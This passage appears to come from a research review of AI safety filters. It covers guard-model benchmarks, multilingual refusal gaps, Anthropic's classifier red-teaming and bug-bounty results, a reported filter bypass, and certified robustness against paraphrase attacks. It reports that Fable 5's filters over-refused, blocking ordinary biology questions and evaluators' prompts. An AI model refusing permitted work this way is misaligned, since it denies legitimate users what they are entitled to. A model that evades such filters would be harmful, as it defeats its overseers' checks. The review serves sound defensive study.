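A filter can have a small gap because it is equally unreliable everywhere. Young recommends choosing guard models by how small the gap is, but Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which has the smallest, caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and blocked about 26% of the harmless ones.

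Stability across different instructions also did not predict how well a model handled new prompts. Young tested each guard model with seven templates for the instructions that told it how to classify. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy changed by only one point across the templates, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm in general, but it had the largest drop on new prompts.

The evidence is limited because the people who ran the study also wrote the new prompts and chose styles they expected to succeed. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. Some of the prompts could also come from a legitimate user. The public prompts may have been in the models' training data, or the new prompts may be harder because their harm is less explicit. Young acknowledges that the results cannot separate these explanations.

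A guard model can also write a substantive answer to a harmful prompt instead of a label. Young found that two of the ten models sometimes did this, in 11% and 14% of cases. A vote between "harmful" and "harmless" has no category for such an answer unless the operator decides in advance how to count it.

Results for other languages are less uniform. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that guard models from every family scored highest in English, where the best reached F1 scores of 97 to 99. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. *UbuntuGuard* concludes that English results are a misleading guide to performance in languages with little training data.

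Most other measurements concern chat models' own refusals, which are a separate safeguard from filters. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), the chat model Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% in Turkish. However, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. An operator therefore has to test each language separately, because safeguards are not always weaker in an unfamiliar language.

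### What developers report about their own filters

Anthropic tries to make the training data as varied as the attacks it expects. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Language models generate examples from these rules, and the examples are then translated, paraphrased and combined with known attack styles. Automated attacks supply further examples.

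Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its harmful-content filters, and those who took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about dangerous weapons. Nobody found one method that got answers to all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but this version also blocked many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of attacks that were not in its training data, compared with 14% refused by the model without filters. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

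The 2026 system lowered refusals to 0.05% of traffic and used a fraction of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues consider a vulnerability serious when a single attack obtains sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Anthropic system | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
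| One classifier for prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers found only one serious vulnerability in the final system in 198,000 attempts, so its lead over the previous generation could be due to chance. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The vulnerability took 30 hours to find, far longer than the failures of Redwood's classifier, but it also had to achieve much more than one misclassified sentence. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the target questions.

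A developer can accept more false alarms in exchange for security without having a certificate, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the filter blocks although they are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past the filter tends to reach only low-risk material. This margin resembles a certified radius, but it consists of kinds of request rather than numbers of edits, and nobody has proved how far it extends.

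Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the filter. Anthropic says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. The company retrained the filter, which now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, so besides using filters, it trains the model to refuse and later analyses how people use it.

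Fable 5's safeguards hindered legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent evaluators could not test the model fully because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model. Its filter initially blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), more detailed rules and retraining later cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85%, although professional research questions remained blocked. Drawing more noisy copies would not by itself give a smoothed filter the same improvement, because more copies settle a close vote but don't teach the base classifier which biology questions are harmless.

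### Floor or false assurance

Some researchers value certificates as a minimum guarantee of robustness. A certificate rules out every attack within its perturbation budget, including attacks that nobody has invented, so an attacker has to make larger changes to the input. The best evidence for this view comes from the spam tests, in which the smoothed classifier AdaptDel withstood automated word replacement far better than a conventionally hardened one. A spammer who must preserve most of the original wording has few alternatives to replacing words.

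In their position paper, Cullen, Montague and colleagues concede that partial protection is still protection, but warn that certificates may provide "security theater", because an operator who hears the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences. Their technical point, that certificates do not distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones, is well supported. Their claim about operators is a plausible prediction. They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations, but offer none.

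Developers such as Anthropic rely on broad synthetic training data, repeated human attacks and monitoring. This approach has been tested under the conditions that matter for safety filters, where attackers choose their inputs freely and refusal rates are measured on real traffic. But the evidence of robustness consists of failed attempts to break the filters, mostly by or for the developer, which do not prove that the next attacker will fail. The approach also needs constant upkeep. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

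The usefulness of a certificate depends on how hard it is for an attacker to leave the certified region. This may be quite hard for a spammer who must keep a long advertisement intact, but it takes almost no effort for someone asking a short question, because a small language model can produce a paraphrase that changes the text more than the certificate covers. Certificates are therefore a reasonable addition to a filter for long documents or slightly altered images, but the evidence favours broad training and monitoring as the main defence for a chat system.

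No developer appears to have described a deployed safety filter that uses randomized smoothing or gradient regularisation. Sharma and colleagues' published training loss for their output classifier has no penalty on input gradients. Cunningham and colleagues use logit smoothing, which averages a classifier's scores over 16 consecutive tokens of one text but uses no randomly altered copies and gives no certificate. Sharma and colleagues omit some details for security reasons, so unpublished uses are possible. Cullen and colleagues describe certification research as still at low technological readiness, so widespread use is unlikely.
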